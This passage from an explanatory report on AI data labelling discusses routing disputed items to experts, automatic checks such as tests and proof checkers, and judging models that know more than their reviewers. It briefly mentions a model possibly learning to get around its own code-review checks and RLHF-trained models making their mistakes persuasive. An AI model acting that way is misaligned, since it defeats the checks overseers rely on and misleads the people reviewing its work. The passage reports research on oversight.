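Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. The experiment also did not compare the models with individual specialists. A lawyer working alone would not always match the agreed label either, so the gap between a model and a single specialist may be smaller than it appears from these figures.

### Sending experts the disagreements

Models can also help a company decide which items need a specialist. Nakamura and colleagues found that models' judgments differed much more on texts that the students had disagreed about. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone.

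He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among models to improve labelling rules. Two education experts had spent six months developing rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. The researchers went back to the first version of these rules and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks. They picked 120 remarks on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 and explained their choices, which took just under three hours. Another model then used the explanations to rewrite the rules.

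| Rules the six models followed | Agreement with the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% |
| After experts edited a model's proposed changes | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| After experts spent six months revising them | 57.8% |
| After experts answered a model's questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| After experts labelled and explained disputed cases | 64.9% |

Editing a model's draft was a poor use of the experts' time, perhaps because the model had to guess how to settle each disputed case before they saw it. Explaining individual cases worked much better. But three hours of work did not really replace six months of it, because the experts had already finished the long project and learned from it. Nobody knows how well people new to the material would have done. The evidence also comes from a single project, and even with the best rules, the models disagreed with the experts on more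 than a third of remarks.

Models can share mistakes just as generalists can, so specialists would still have to check some of the items that get unanimous labels. Using models from different companies helps, since He and colleagues found that labels varied more across companies than within one.

### Checks that need no rater

For some mathematics and code, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so no person has to judge it. The program can compare a final number with the known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. An answer's tone doesn't affect these checks, and the developer can use the results directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without preference labels or a reward model trained on them.

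People still have to decide what the computer should check. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement matches the original question. Tests can also miss errors, as they did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Specialists are therefore more useful for writing tests and specifications than for rating finished answers, and raters can still judge whether an explanation is clear.

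Automatic checks that rely on a model's judgment are less dependable. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the checks they use in training than from the reviewer they give to programmers, because catching errors matters more in training. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the team also watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They have found none so far, but say there is no clean way to measure this.

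Most medical and legal answers have no equivalent test. A program can check the arithmetic behind a paracetamol dose, but it can check whether the dose is safe only if someone has already given it a trusted source.

### When the model knows more than the specialist

Even specialists increasingly have to judge answers beyond their knowledge, such as the best models' answers to GPQA questions. A company that always sided with the specialist on such questions would make its labels worse.

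Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of two-option questions, a specialist on 85 percent and a generalist on 55 percent, and their errors are independent. The specialist will disagree with the model on an average of 18.5 questions in 100. The model will be right on about 14 of those, but the other four or so are most of its five mistakes. The generalist will disagree with the model on 45.5 questions, which include fewer than three of the mistakes.

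| Who checks the model | Disagreements per 100 questions | Model mistakes among them | Share of disagreements where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 18.5 | 4.25 | 23% |
| Generalist | 45.5 | 2.75 | 6% |

The specialist is now a poor final judge, but their disagreements with the model help find its errors. A company can use sources, tests or a second specialist to investigate 18 or 19 disagreements. The generalist's objections are hardly more informative than picking questions at random, which would find an error 5 percent of the time. Real specialists may do worse, because a question that is hard for the model is often hard for them too.

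AI help alone doesn't solve the problem, since experts may reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment from Carnegie Mellon University, asked experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience to judge whether tutors had praised students correctly. The non-tutors tended to follow the AI's suggestions and became more accurate. The tutors often overrode correct suggestions and gained less. People working with the AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the AI by itself. Following the AI worked better on this task because it was usually right, but someone who always follows it will never catch its mistakes.

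### What would show that assisted generalists are enough

A convincing test would give generalists and specialists the same items and the same AI help, and would also record the AI's verdict without a human rater. The correct answers would have to come from a separate source, such as hidden tests or a slow review by several specialists. The experiments with CriticGPT, sandwiching and debate each lack at least one of these comparisons.

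Generalists with AI assistance would be good enough if they caught nearly as many of the AI's mistakes as assisted specialists did, rejected no more of its correct answers, and cost less, including their research time. They would also have to do better than the AI alone. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure because a generalist who always agrees with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time also scores 95 percent but contributes nothing.

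Such a test needs around 400 wrong answers to measure the share that generalists catch to within about five percentage points. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, collecting that many takes around 8,000 ordinary items. Inserting errors by hand is easier, but McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs differed from natural ones. The wrong answers should also come from a model trained with RLHF, because it may have learned to make its mistakes persuasive. The company would have to repeat the test for each subject, and again whenever it released a stronger model.
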